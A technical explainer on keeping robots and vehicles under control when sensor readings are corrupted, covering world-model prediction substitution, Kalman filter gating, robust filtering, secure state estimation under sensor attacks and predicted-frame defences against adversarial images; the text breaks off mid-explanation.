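# Acting on a model's predictions when sensor readings cannot be trusted

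## What it means to act on a prediction instead of a sensor

Robots, drones and self-driving cars choose their actions from sensor readings, but sensors can fail. Low sun whitens a camera image, a cable works loose, or someone broadcasts a false satellite-positioning signal. A controller that has a model of how its surroundings change can keep operating through some of these failures. It predicts what the sensor should show and acts on the prediction when the actual reading looks corrupted. The machine then runs on a calculated position instead of a measured one until the sensor is usable again or the controller stops the machine.

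### The feedback loop

Suppose a small delivery robot is driving down an office corridor. Its *state* is the set of facts about the robot and its surroundings that matter for control, in this example its position along the corridor, distance from the centre line, heading and speed. The controller cannot read the state directly and instead receives an *observation*, the sensor output at one time step, which here is an image from a forward-facing camera. An observation may be incomplete, noisy or false. The *policy* is a rule that turns an observation or an estimate of the state into an action, such as a steering command. In recent systems it is usually a neural network. The robot moves, the state changes, and the next image shows the result.

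This loop corrects its own mistakes as long as the observations are roughly right. If the robot strays to the right, the next image shows it and the policy steers left. If the observation is false, the policy corrects an error that does not exist, and keeps doing so for as long as the false reading persists. In *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, Choi, Kate and colleagues caused such a failure on a real quadrotor by inserting false gyroscope data into its control program. The controller countered a rotation that was not happening, and the drone turned over and crashed.

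### Models and predictive mode

A *dynamics model* predicts the next state or observation from the current one and the action taken. For the corridor robot it could be a line of arithmetic: new position equals old position plus speed times elapsed time. A *world model* is a dynamics model that a computer has learned from data, and it usually works on a compressed internal description of the situation, the *latent state*, instead of on raw images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field, define it in two parts. Without the terms for reward, safety cost and the end of a task, these are

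$$z_t = e_\theta(h_t), \qquad p_\theta(z_{t+1}, o_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t).$$

The history $h_t$ contains every observation so far and every earlier action. The learned function $e_\theta$ condenses it into the latent state $z_t$. From $z_t$ and the action $a_t$, the model computes a probability distribution over the next latent state and the next observation $o_{t+1}$.

A latent state differs from the physical state because it retains only what helped the model during training. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that a safe choice depends on. For example, a model that learned from delivery times might discard the fact that a side door is ajar.

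*Substitution* means giving the policy the model's prediction in place of a rejected observation. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) say a controller is in *predictive mode* while it acts on predictions alone, and in *ground-truth mode* the rest of the time. The second name can mislead, since a controller in that mode may still accept a false observation.

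The policy need not change when the controller enters predictive mode. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) trained a policy to swing a pole upright on a moving cart while supplying real observations at only some time steps. At the other steps, the policy received an internal model's output, with no signal to distinguish it from a real observation. The policy still solved the task when one observation in ten was real, and solved it about half the time when one in twenty was. Each real observation also reset the model to the true state, so errors could build up only until the next one.

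### Origins

Acting on predictions is much older than neural networks. Navigators at sea used dead reckoning to work out a ship's position from its last known position, its speed, its heading and the time elapsed. Aircraft inertial navigation systems do the equivalent with measured accelerations and rotations, bridging gaps in the satellite signal and taking a correction when it returns. Process industries have long used virtual sensors, programs that calculate a quantity from other measurements when no instrument measures it directly. In research on attacks against computer-controlled machinery, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems*, date the earliest work they found on replacing attacked readings with model estimates to 2014. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual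 Foresight*, extended this approach to learned policies, with game-playing agents that acted on a predicted video frame when the observed one looked tampered with. Software sensors for drones and rovers followed, and then the world-model system of Zollicoffer and colleagues.

### Five time steps in the corridor

This example with invented numbers illustrates substitution. The corridor is 1.6 metres wide and the robot 0.6 metres, so the robot can stray 50 centimetres from the centre line before it touches a wall. It drives at one metre per second and takes an image every half second. At each step the policy corrects half of whatever offset it receives. The dynamics model predicts the new offset by adding that correction to the old one. This prediction is slightly wrong because a worn wheel also pulls the robot one centimetre to the right per step, which the model leaves out.

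In the table, offsets are in centimetres and positive numbers lie to the right of the centre line.

| Step | Camera reading | True offset without substitution | Predicted offset | True offset with substitution | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 8 | (starts from camera) | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | −40 (glare) | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | −40 (glare) | 26 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | −40 (glare) | 47 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
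| 5 | correct | hits the wall | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 |

At step 1 the camera works, and the policy steers 4 centimetres to the left. At step 2 sunlight from a window floods the image, and the vision software places the robot 40 centimetres left of centre. If a prediction does not replace this reading, the policy commands a move of 20 centimetres to the right at steps 2, 3 and 4. The robot strikes the right-hand wall just before the glare ends.

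With substitution, the controller first compares the reading at step 2 with its prediction. The difference, called the *innovation*, is 44 centimetres, when about one centimetre would be normal. The controller rejects the reading and gives the policy the predicted 4 centimetres instead. It does the same at steps 3 and 4. When the glare ends, the camera reads 4.5 centimetres and the prediction is 0.5. The controller accepts the reading, and the robot steers by camera again.

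### What the controller gives up

The last column of the table shows *drift*, the gap between the predicted state and the true one, which grows while no observation corrects it. By acting on the prediction, the controller avoids a sensor error of unknown size but accepts a model error that grows with time. At step 2 the prediction is much the better choice, since the camera is wrong by 45 centimetres and the model by one. If the glare had lasted, the drift would have reached 50 centimetres after 25 seconds, and the robot would have scraped the right-hand wall while its prediction placed it on the centre line. Nothing in the loop could have measured the gap in the meantime. If the rejected reading was accurate, acting on the prediction is worse from the start, because it adds drift without avoiding any sensor error.

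A learned model's errors seldom grow at a constant rate, because each prediction becomes the input to the next one. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) reports an experiment that withheld new observations from a simulated robot arm for a fixed number of control steps at a time, while its world model went on predicting and replanning. On close variants of the tasks in its training data, the arm still succeeded more than 90% of the time with up to ten steps between observations, but it failed at twenty-five. Because the experimenters chose when to withhold observations, the result measures how long the predictions stayed useful. It doesn't test whether the controller could tell a good image from a bad one, which a working system also has to do.

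The table leaves out a second drawback of acting on a prediction. The model can predict only from what it had taken in before the images stopped and what usually follows from that, so it won't predict that someone will step out of a side door during the glare. Wang and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a robot's internal state no longer includes the location of a hidden obstacle. The model predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. An engineer can measure beforehand how fast the robot's position estimate drifts, but how often people step into the corridor depends on the building.

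### Kinds of corruption

Whether it is better to act on a prediction than on a sensor reading depends on what has gone wrong with the sensor. Random noise is the mildest problem, and every sensor has some. A camera in poor light, for example, adds small random variations to each pixel. These errors have no consistent direction, so averaging several readings removes most of them. A controller that rejected every noisy image would throw away good information. Zollicoffer and colleagues' controller therefore uses clean observations as they are, cleans up lightly noisy ones, and rejects only those that are heavily corrupted.

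A dead sensor is easy to recognise because it delivers nothing or a constant zero. It will not recover by itself, so prediction can only cover the time the controller needs to switch to another sensor or stop. A frozen sensor is harder to recognise because it repeats an old image that looks flawless. The corridor robot would keep receiving its last good picture, with the same 8-centimetre offset, and the only sign of trouble would be that the picture stays the same while the wheels turn.

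Delay calls for a different response. A late reading accurately describes an earlier moment. If the controller knows how late the reading is, then instead of rejecting it, the controller can use it to correct its estimate for that moment and run the model forward through the actions taken since. Unknown delay is harder to handle. Zollicoffer and colleagues simulated lag by feeding a driving agent stale frames for several steps, which covers both a delayed and a frozen sensor. The agent had several views of the road and could drop the ones it judged unreliable. Its performance stayed fairly steady under glare because it consistently identified the overexposed views, but its scores fell on every task as the lag grew worse.

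Glare, fog and dust are natural disturbances that tend to be obvious in an image and to pass, which suits a method that works best for short periods. They also affect every camera facing the same way. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from the US road-safety regulator to Tesla about its driver-assistance software, describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common and distinguishes them from conditions that a vehicle can counter itself, such as rain with its wipers or darkness with its headlights. The letter concerns nine crashes, and the alleged defect, still under investigation, is that the software failed to detect its degraded vision and warn the driver. The same failure would prevent substitution, because a controller that does not detect a bad image never enters predictive mode.

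Deliberate falsification differs from all of these because somebody chooses the error. Lu and colleagues separate attacks through software and networks, where the attacker injects, delays or blocks measurements, from attacks through the physical surroundings. The physical attacks include using fake GPS signals to steer a yacht off course and using ultrasound to disturb motion sensors. Choi and colleagues add magnetic fields aimed at the wheel-speed sensors of anti-lock brakes. An attack on the corridor robot would be harder to detect if it shifted the reading by two centimetres per step instead of 45 at once, because the innovation would stay small. An attacker can also keep up an obvious falsification so that the controller stays in predictive mode until drift causes harm.

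### The alternatives

The simplest alternative to substituting a prediction is to hold the last good sensor value. In the corridor, the policy would keep receiving an offset of 8 centimetres and keep steering 4 centimetres to the left. At step 5 the robot would be 4 centimetres left of centre, about as close as substitution brings it. If the value were held for longer, the robot would hit the left-hand wall in just under ten seconds, compared with 25 seconds using the drifting prediction. For an interruption of a second or so, a world model may therefore offer very little advantage.

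Another sensor is better than either if it works, because it measures the present and does not drift. It can be a different kind of sensor. Lu and colleagues give the example of a car whose camera, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder) can each measure the distance to an obstacle ahead. Two sideways-facing rangefinders would measure the corridor robot's offset without a camera. Identical spares protect less well, since whatever disturbs one is likely to disturb the others. Choi and colleagues note that a majority vote among three sensors fails once an attacker has compromised two.

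The robot can also stop, which is often the right choice in a corridor. A drone in the air doesn't have that option, and a car at speed must first reach a safe place to stop, such as the shoulder of the road. Getting there takes several more seconds of driving, so a vehicle may need predictions even to stop.

The remaining alternative is to filter. The standard tool, a Kalman filter, blends each observation with a prediction according to how uncertain each one is. If it gave the two equal weight at step 2, it would put the robot 18 centimetres left of centre, and the policy would still steer in the wrong direction, but by 9 centimetres to the right instead of 20. Engineers can also set the filter to discard a reading that is too far from its prediction. The filter then continues on the prediction alone, as the substituting controller does.

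## Filtering and state estimation, the standard alternative

In the corridor example, a filter that gave the camera and the prediction equal weight put the robot 18 centimetres to the left of centre. A Kalman filter instead calculates the weights from two variances, one for the likely error of the prediction and one for the likely error of the sensor. Rudolf Kálmán published the method in 1960, the Apollo navigation computer ran an early version, and drone autopilots still run later versions. The filter needs little computation and is well understood, so a world model that replaces sensor readings has to offer something the filter lacks.

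### One cycle of the Kalman filter

Suppose the robot also needs to know how far along the corridor it is, and a radio beacon at the end of the corridor gives it a distance reading. The filter stores an estimate of the position, $\hat{x}$, and a variance $P$, the expected squared error of that estimate. Each cycle begins with a prediction:

$$\hat{x}^- = \hat{x} + d, \qquad P^- = P + Q.$$

Here $d$ is the distance the wheels should have covered since the last reading. The process noise $Q$ is the variance that one step of driving adds, because wheels slip and floors are uneven. The minus sign marks values from before the new reading. When the reading $o$ arrives, the filter computes the innovation and the variance that the innovation ought to have:

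$$\nu = o - \hat{x}^-, \qquad S = P^- + R,$$

where $R$ is the variance of the sensor. It then works out a weight for the reading, the *gain*:

$$K = \frac{P^-}{P^- + R}.$$

The gain is close to one when the prediction is much less certain than the sensor, and close to zero in the opposite case. Finally the filter moves the estimate by that fraction of the innovation and reduces the variance:

$$\hat{x} = \hat{x}^- + K\nu, \qquad P = (1-K)P^-.$$

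If the predicted position is 10 metres with variance 1, the sensor variance is 4 and the process noise is 0.2 (all variances in square metres), the gain is 1/(1+4), or 0.2. A reading of 12 metres gives an innovation of 2 metres, so the estimate moves to 10.4 metres and its variance falls to 0.8. The next step of driving adds 0.2, which returns the variance to 1 and keeps the gain at 0.2, so the filter has reached a steady state.

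The variances in this calculation never depend on the readings. Yang and Boyd (2025) point out in *Iteratively Saturated Kalman Filtering* that an engineer can therefore compute them before the machine takes its first measurement. This saves computing time, but it also means that the reported uncertainty is the same whether a reading is true or false. If someone spoofs the beacon so that it reads 30 metres, the filter moves the estimate to 14 metres and reports a variance of 0.8, the same as after the good reading. If the robot is really at 10 metres, the estimate is now off by about four and a half reported standard deviations.

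A real filter tracks several quantities at once, using matrices instead of single numbers. The matrices also record how errors in different quantities are correlated, so a reading of one quantity can correct the estimates of others. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, part of the manual for an open-source autopilot, gives the example of a satellite position reading that corrects the drone's estimated velocity, angles and constant gyroscope error, none of which the receiver measured.

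If the model is linear, the noise averages to zero and all the variances are correct, no linear estimator has a smaller mean squared error than the Kalman filter. If the noise is also Gaussian, no estimator of any kind does better. Glare, spoofing and dead cables violate these assumptions. *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes* (Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues, 2024) proves that the effect of a single false reading on an ordinary Kalman filter has no upper limit. In the example, a reading of 1,000 metres would move the estimate to 208 metres.

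### Gating, and what happens while the filter coasts

The usual protection is a *gate*, a test that the innovation must pass before the filter uses the reading. The gate compares the normalised innovation squared, $\nu^2/S$, with a threshold. When the filter's assumptions hold, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution, and for a single measured quantity it stays below 6.63 in 99% of cases. With the threshold set at 6.63, the 12-metre reading passes with a score of 4/5, or 0.8, and the 30-metre reading fails with a score of 400/5, or 80. When the prediction is 10 metres, this gate accepts readings between about 4.2 and 15.8 metres.

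Drone software does this routinely. ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* describes a test ratio for each sensor, which is the same kind of score scaled so that the limit is 1. The filter rejects data when the ratio is above 1. With good sensors, the ratio typically stays below 0.3 in flight.

Rejecting a reading is the same as setting the gain to zero. The update leaves the estimate and its variance at their predicted values, and whatever uses the estimate receives the prediction. This is full substitution, so a gated Kalman filter needs no separate predictive mode. The filter also tracks how uncertain its estimate becomes. While it *coasts*, or runs on predictions alone, each step adds 0.2 to the variance. After ten rejected readings the variance is 3, a standard deviation of 1.7 metres. After twenty it is 5, or 2.2 metres. An engineer can compare these standard deviations with the distance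 to the nearest obstacle. The next accepted reading gets more weight than usual, with a gain of 0.43 after ten rejections and 0.56 after twenty.

The reported uncertainty is only as accurate as the value of $Q$. The formula assumes that errors in successive steps are independent and partly cancel, so the standard deviation grows roughly with the square root of time. A constant error adds up instead. If a worn wheel leaves the robot 0.3 metres short at every step, then after twenty steps without a reading the estimate is off by 6 metres, but the reported standard deviation is only 2.2 metres. The standard remedy is to add the constant error to the state, so that the filter can estimate its size while the sensor still works and subtract it afterwards. The navigation filter of PX4, another open-source autopilot, estimates the bias of its gyroscopes in this way.

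A gate has a more basic problem, which is that a large innovation shows only that the prediction and the reading disagree. Suppose the robot is waiting at 10 metres and a caretaker wheels it to 18. The beacon is right and the prediction is wrong, but the score is 64/5, or 12.8, so the gate rejects the reading. It rejects 24 readings before the growing variance widens it enough to accept one. The PX4 autopilot relies on the same widening to start accepting satellite positions again after a long rejection, according to a reply in the PX4 forum thread *EKF2 Innovation Rejection*. But the widening also lets false readings through. If the spoofed beacon keeps reporting 30 metres to a stationary robot, the gate accepts the reading after 277 rejections, or 28 seconds at ten readings per second. By then the gain has risen to 0.93, so the estimate jumps to almost 29 metres.

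Engineers can also narrow a gate by accident. They often adjust $R$ until the innovations have the spread that the filter predicts. If they use only readings that passed the gate, they set $R$ too low, because the gate has already removed the largest innovations. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Barak Or, 2025) derives the exact shrinkage. For one measured quantity, accepted innovations have 92% of the true variance behind a 99% gate and 76% behind a 95% gate. Lowering $R$ to match tightens the gate, which rejects more good readings and biases the next adjustment. On a rough calculation that holds the true spread fixed, repeated tuning of a 95% gate ends with about 18% of good readings rejected instead of 5%. Dividing the accepted scores by the shrinkage factor prevents this tightening. In the paper's tracking simulations, the corrected procedure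 stayed close to the true noise level, while the ordinary one arrived at a wrong value.

### Giving doubtful readings less weight

A gate treats a reading just inside its limit as perfectly good and one just outside as worthless. Robust filters make the transition gradual. Duran-Martin and colleagues do it with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, which replaces the sensor variance $R$ by $R/w^2$. A weight of 1 gives the ordinary Kalman filter. A weight of 0 makes the sensor infinitely uncertain, so the gain is zero and the filter coasts. A gate switches between these two values. The soft version computes

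$$w = \left(1 + \frac{\nu^2}{c^2}\right)^{-1/2},$$

where $c$ sets how large an innovation must be before it loses much of its influence. With $c$ at 4 metres, the 12-metre reading moves the estimate to 10.33 and the 30-metre reading only to 10.19. A wilder reading has less effect than a moderately odd one, and at this variance no single reading can move the estimate by more than 45 centimetres.

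Yang and Boyd instead cap the innovation at a threshold, below which their filter behaves like an ordinary Kalman filter. In one of their experiments the best threshold was 1.8 sensor standard deviations. That would be 3.6 metres here, so the 30-metre reading would move the estimate by 0.72 metres.

The table applies the four treatments to the beacon example. The last column assumes that the robot is standing still at 10 metres and that the spoofed reading repeats ten times.

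| Treatment | After one reading of 12 m | After one reading of 30 m | After ten readings of 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kalman filter | 10.4 m | 14.0 m | 27.9 m |
| 99% gate | 10.4 m | 10.0 m | 10.0 m |
| Soft weight, $c$ = 4 m | 10.3 m | 10.2 m | 13.6 m |
| Limited innovation, 3.6 m | 10.4 m | 10.7 m | 17.2 m |

Soft methods handle isolated errors well, but a persistent false reading gradually pulls the estimate toward itself. A hard gate resists lasting faults, such as glare or a spoofed signal, for longer.

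Duran-Martin and colleagues tested robust filters against isolated errors by tracking a simulated moving object over 500 runs of 1,000 steps each. In one version the sensor noise produced frequent extreme values, and in another each reading had a 5% chance of centring on twice the true position. Both their soft weight and their hard threshold followed the object more closely than the ordinary filter did and took no longer to run. However, the hard threshold had a long tail of runs with large errors in the version with doubled readings. Unlike the gate described above, it divided the innovation by the sensor's variance alone, so the threshold does not widen while the filter coasts.

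Yang and Boyd simulated a vehicle with occasional large errors in both its readings and its motion. One reading in ten had a hundred times the usual variance, and one push in ten had ten times the usual variance. The root-mean-square error was 4.55 for the ordinary Kalman filter and 3.43 for a filter that only limited the innovation. A second pass, which also let the estimate move away from the prediction after a sudden push, reduced the error to 3.19. This pass addresses the caretaker's problem because it allows for a wrong prediction as well as a wrong sensor. Without the outliers, the robust filter did slightly worse than the ordinary one, with an error of 1.50 against 1.40. In a second test, on a chain of chemical reactors, its error was about 15% higher. This loss of accuracy is modest, but it is worth accepting only if the machine's sensors do fail.

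### Extended and particle filters

The formulas so far assume that the reading is a linear function of the state, which is not true of many sensors. Suppose the beacon is in a side room 3 metres from the robot's path, instead of at the end of the corridor. When the robot is $x$ metres past the point nearest the beacon, the distance reading is $\sqrt{x^2 + 9}$. An *extended Kalman filter* replaces this curve with its tangent at the predicted position and applies the ordinary formulas. The approximation is good as long as the prediction is close, but the tangent is flat directly opposite the beacon. If the filter predicts $x = 0$ and the robot is really at $x = 4$, the reading is 5 metres instead of the expected 3, yet the estimate does not move because the gain is zero. Such mistakes are more likely after a long period of coasting, because the filter takes the tangent at a position that has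 drifted.

A *particle filter* avoids the tangent by keeping many guesses about the state, perhaps a thousand, and moving each one through the dynamics model with some random slip. When a reading arrives, the filter weights each guess by how probable the reading would be if that guess were true, then draws a new set in proportion to the weights. A reading of 5 metres would leave one cluster at $x = 4$ and another at $x = -4$, which is correct until more readings arrive. A Kalman filter cannot represent two possibilities because it has a single estimate and variance. Particle methods need a lot of computation, as Yang and Boyd note, and Duran-Martin and colleagues left them out of their comparison because they scale badly to states with many variables. A particle filter also does not solve the problem of false readings by itself. If its sensor model treats a 30-metre reading as nearly impossible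 everywhere, the few guesses that happen to lie closest to that reading get almost all the weight.

All of these filters need a hand-written function for how the state produces the reading. This function is one line for a beacon, but for a camera it would have to draw every pixel from the robot's position, the lighting and the furniture. The common solution is to train a neural network to extract one number from the image, such as the offset from the centre line. A gated filter then treats that number as a reading from a simple sensor, whereas a world model learns the whole filter.

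### The world model in Dreamer agents as a learned filter

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a world model from experience and train their policy on situations that the model generates. The core of that model is the *recurrent state-space model*, which *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes as a pair of distributions over the latent state. Together with the network that carries the memory forward, they are

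$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t).$$

In this model, $h_t$ is a fixed-size summary of the past. The network $f$ computes it from the previous summary, the previous latent variable and the last action. The *prior* $p$ predicts the current latent variable $\hat{z}_t$ from $h_t$ alone. The *posterior* $q$ also uses the observation $o_t$ and gives the corrected value $z_t$. The policy chooses an action based on $h_t$ and $z_t$.

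The prior corresponds to the Kalman filter's prediction and the posterior to its update. The posterior network has learned from examples how far an image should change the latent state, rather than using an explicit gain. To substitute the prediction, the controller passes $\hat{z}_t$ to the policy in place of $z_t$, which amounts to skipping the update.

Even the rejection test has a counterpart. Zollicoffer and colleagues measure surprise as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between the posterior and the prior. Applied to the scalar Kalman filter, the same measure works out as

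$$\text{surprise} = \frac{K}{2}\cdot\frac{\nu^2}{S} + \frac{-K - \ln(1-K)}{2}.$$

The 12-metre reading has a surprise of 0.09, and the 30-metre reading has a surprise of 8.0. At a given gain, surprise is the gate's test score multiplied by one constant and added to another, so for a linear system in steady state, a threshold on surprise rejects the same readings as a chi-square gate. A learned model has no chi-square table to supply the threshold, so engineers have to set it from data.

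The learned filter can work directly from images, follow dynamics that nobody has written as equations, and track quantities that nobody listed in advance, such as the positions of other cars. But it is much harder to supervise than a coasting Kalman filter, because the spread of its prior is not in metres and a supervisor cannot compare it directly with the distance to a wall.

That spread may also be wrong. *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Becker and Neumann, 2022) traces one error to training in which a later observation cannot revise the model's estimate of an earlier moment. In the paper's example, a person claims to have a hamster in a box, and then a cat jumps out. The sensible conclusion is that the person lied. A learner that cannot revise its first belief has to conclude that hamsters sometimes turn into cats, so it overestimates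 how random the world is. Becker and Neumann confirmed the effect on a small linear system with known noise. Training that allowed revision recovered the correct noise level, while the recurrent state-space method overestimated it considerably and learned dynamics about ten times further from the truth.

These models also don't separately estimate the uncertainty that comes from having too little training data. According to Becker and Neumann, the exaggerated randomness partly compensates for this on ordinary tasks, because it keeps the agent from relying too heavily on details of the model. But it hurts performance when images are missing or objects are hidden, which is when predictions must replace sensor readings. The model's uncertainty estimate can then be too high on a familiar stretch of road and too low in a place that wasn't in its training data. Becker and Neumann's alternative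 runs actual Kalman updates in the latent space and skips the update when an observation is missing. It estimates the uncertainty from limited training data separately, by randomly switching off parts of the network. Their version matched the standard model on ordinary benchmarks and did better on tasks with occlusions, missing images, or sensors running at different rates.

Giving up the filter also means giving up proofs of stability. For a linear system whose sensors reveal every part of the state that could grow without bound, the variance of the Kalman filter's estimate settles at a known level if observations arrive often enough. No comparable result covers a recurrent network that runs on its own predictions, so confidence in it has to come from testing.

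In their experiments with a single sensor, Zollicoffer and colleagues compared their method with the unprotected world model, a median filter that smooths the image, and another learned model designed to ignore noise. They did not test a gated Kalman filter fed by a vision network. The published results therefore show that rejecting bad images helps a world-model agent, but not that such an agent handles them better than a conventional estimator would. For a quantity that a short equation can predict, such as position or speed, the conventional estimator is the safer default.

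### When an attacker controls some of the sensors

Prediction is unnecessary if the uncorrupted sensors still determine the state. *Secure state estimation* is the study of when the state can be recovered without knowing which sensors are false. In *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2014) consider a linear system with $p$ sensors. An attacker controls at most $s$ of them and can make those report anything. The estimator collects readings over a short window and looks for a state that agrees with all but $s$ of the sensors.

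A system is *$r$-sparse observable* if its state can still be determined after removing any $r$ sensors. Without noise, the estimator can always identify the true state if and only if the system is $2s$-sparse observable. To see why the factor is two, suppose two states are each consistent with all but at most $s$ of the $p$ sensors. At least $p - 2s$ sensors are then consistent with both, and if those sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same.

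So no method can guarantee recovery once half the sensors are under attack. If two of four rangefinders put the robot on the centre line and two put it 40 centimetres to the left, there is no way to tell from the readings which pair is right. Majority voting among three sensors, which Choi and colleagues warned about, fails for the same reason.

A majority of uncompromised sensors is not always enough to identify the true state, however. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) simulates a vehicle with eight sensors, two for each of two position coordinates and two for each of the corresponding velocities. The attacker controls three, including one position sensor for each coordinate. The other five are uncompromised, but the estimator finds four different states that fit the readings equally well. One attacked position sensor would be enough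 to create ambiguity, because only one other sensor measures that coordinate and velocity readings cannot supply an absolute position. Two sensors for the same quantity can reveal an attack, but it takes a third to show which one is false. The velocities are better protected because the estimator can also use the dynamics model to calculate them from successive positions, which serves as an additional sensor reading.

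When several states remain possible, Tan and colleagues' controller considers only actions that keep every candidate state within safe limits, and takes the one closest to the intended action. In the simulation, both the real vehicle and its fake counterpart stayed inside the permitted area. The approach works only if such an action exists. If two candidates are on opposite sides of an obstacle, there might be no action that is safe for both. And if the uncorrupted sensors alone cannot determine the state, the number of candidates can be infinite.

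Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, argues that the limit of one half is too strict. The method computes a candidate state from each possible set of uncompromised sensors and looks for a value that occurs repeatedly. This can work even when most sensors are under attack, if their false readings do not agree with one another. However, an attacker who coordinates the readings around one false state can also produce a repeated value. Liu derives conditions under which the method fails, but judges them hard for an attacker to bring about. In one of the paper's examples, with two of three sensors under attack, the method produces three candidate states, including the true one, with no way to tell which is true. The limit of one half still holds in the worst case, and a safety argument should use it unless there is good reason to think the attacker cannot coordinate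 the false readings.

Identifying the attacked sensors can also require a lot of computation. If 5 of 20 sensors are under attack, there are 15,504 possible sets to check. Shoukry and colleagues use a logic solver to rule out many sets at once, and report that their method runs about ten times faster than alternatives. Tan and colleagues check every set and warn that their approach may not scale to large systems.

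### Choosing a method

When an outage may be long, spare sensors that fail independently help more than a better predictor. In practice, engineers combine the methods. For example, they test each of several sensors against the model's prediction and rely on the prediction alone only when all of the sensors fail the test.

| Method | Suits | Requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard substitution by a world model | A policy that works from images, during short and obvious corruption | Training data like the conditions in use, and a rejection threshold set from data | No dependable measure of how far the prediction has drifted |
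| Gating in a Kalman filter | Mostly good readings with occasional gross errors | A dynamics model and realistic values for $Q$ and $R$ | Rejects true readings after a sudden real change |
| Soft weighting | Readings of uneven quality with isolated errors | A tuned threshold | A persistent false reading drags the estimate along |
| Sensor redundancy | Long outages and deliberate attacks | Sensors that fail independently, and a state that remains observable without any $2s$ of them | A shared disturbance, or more than $s$ false sensors |

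## Replacing the input of a learned policy

A gated Kalman filter gives the controller an estimate in the same form whether it accepts or rejects a reading. A learned policy may take an image, a latent state or several sensor streams as input, and it can act erratically when that input is unlike its training data. The designer therefore has to decide both when to reject an observation and what to give the policy in its place.

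### Four substitutes

Suppose the corridor robot has two sideways-facing rangefinders as well as its camera, and the glare begins. The controller could generate the image the camera would have produced without glare and pass it to the policy. If the policy works from a latent state, the controcould pass it the predicted latent state instead of an image. It could also leave out the camera input and let the policy rely on the rangefinders. Or it could try to remove the glare from the image, using earlier images to infer what the glare hides.

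| Substitute | Advantage | Requirement | Poor choice when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted image | Works with an existing policy that reads images | A model that predicts every detail the policy uses | The surroundings are varied or hard to predict |
| Predicted latent state | Needs little computation and has a form the policy already uses | A policy trained on the world model's latent states | The outage is long |
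| Remaining sensors | Measure the present, so they do not drift | Sensors that fail separately, and training with missing inputs | One disturbance affects every sensor |
| Repaired observation | Keeps whatever true information the reading still contains | Errors like those in the repair model's training data | The reading is blank, or wrong by a constant amount |

### A predicted image

Lin and colleagues designed their 2017 defence against *adversarial examples*, images that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice, but in a way calculated to make a neural network choose wrongly. In their tests, no pixel changed by more than 0.003 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image. The attacker knew all of the policy's parameters and used them to calculate the changes.

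The defence adds a second network, $G$, which predicts the current video frame $x_t$ from the last $m$ frames and actions. The policy $\pi$ then runs twice, once on the frame it received and once on the predicted frame $\hat{x}_t$:

$$\hat{x}_t = G(x_{t-m},\dots,x_{t-1},\,a_{t-m},\dots,a_{t-1}), \qquad D = \lVert \pi(\hat{x}_t) - \pi(x_t) \rVert_1.$$

Each run produces a probability for every available action, and $D$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the probabilities of moving up, staying and moving down are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the predicted frame, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for the received one. Then $D$ is 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. If $D$ exceeds a threshold, the controller treats the received frame as an attack and uses the probabilities from the predicted frame. Comparing actions works because the attacker is trying to change the action.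 A pixel-by-pixel comparison would probably miss these attacks, because ordinary prediction errors are larger than the attacker's changes.

To train the frame predictor, Lin and colleagues recorded a million frames per game from policies that already played well, with a random action 30% of the time for variety. They first trained it to predict one step ahead, then three and five. They used no attacked frames in training, so the defence does not depend on a particular method of attack.

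They tested it on five Atari games (Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man), using three standard algorithms to generate the attacks. With half of all time steps under attack, the alarm generally did better than three detectors that examine one image at a time, counting only attacks that changed the policy's action. The distance $D$ also remained a usable signal when the attack lasted 200 frames in a row.

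Lin and colleagues then varied the *attack ratio*, the probability of an attack at each time step, from 0 to 1. Agents that acted on the predicted frame kept a good score even when a large share of the steps was under attack, but agents that took a random action after each alarm did not, so detection alone was not enough to preserve the score. Among copies of the Pong predictor from six stages of its training, those with smaller pixel errors detected attacks more reliably.

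These results are weaker evidence about glare or a dead camera. The predictor always used frames from the game, including attacked ones, and never its own earlier output. It could run through 200 attacked frames without accumulating drift because each one still contained an almost perfect picture of the game. A blinded camera provides no such picture, so the predictor would have to work from its own previous predictions, and drift could accumulate.

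Lin and colleagues tested the defence only against an attacker who did not know about it. An attacker who did know could, for example, start the attack $m$ steps early to mislead the predictor as well. Lin and colleagues also expect the method to work better for games and indoor robots than in open surroundings, where images vary too much for accurate prediction.

### A predicted latent state

A world-model agent can act on a predicted latent state without generating a convincing image. Dreamer agents can do this because they already train on generated latent states. Zollicoffer and colleagues use this approach in the version of their system for agents with one sensor.

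The controller first has the world model encode the image $x$ and reconstruct it. It then calculates the average error over the $N$ pixels:

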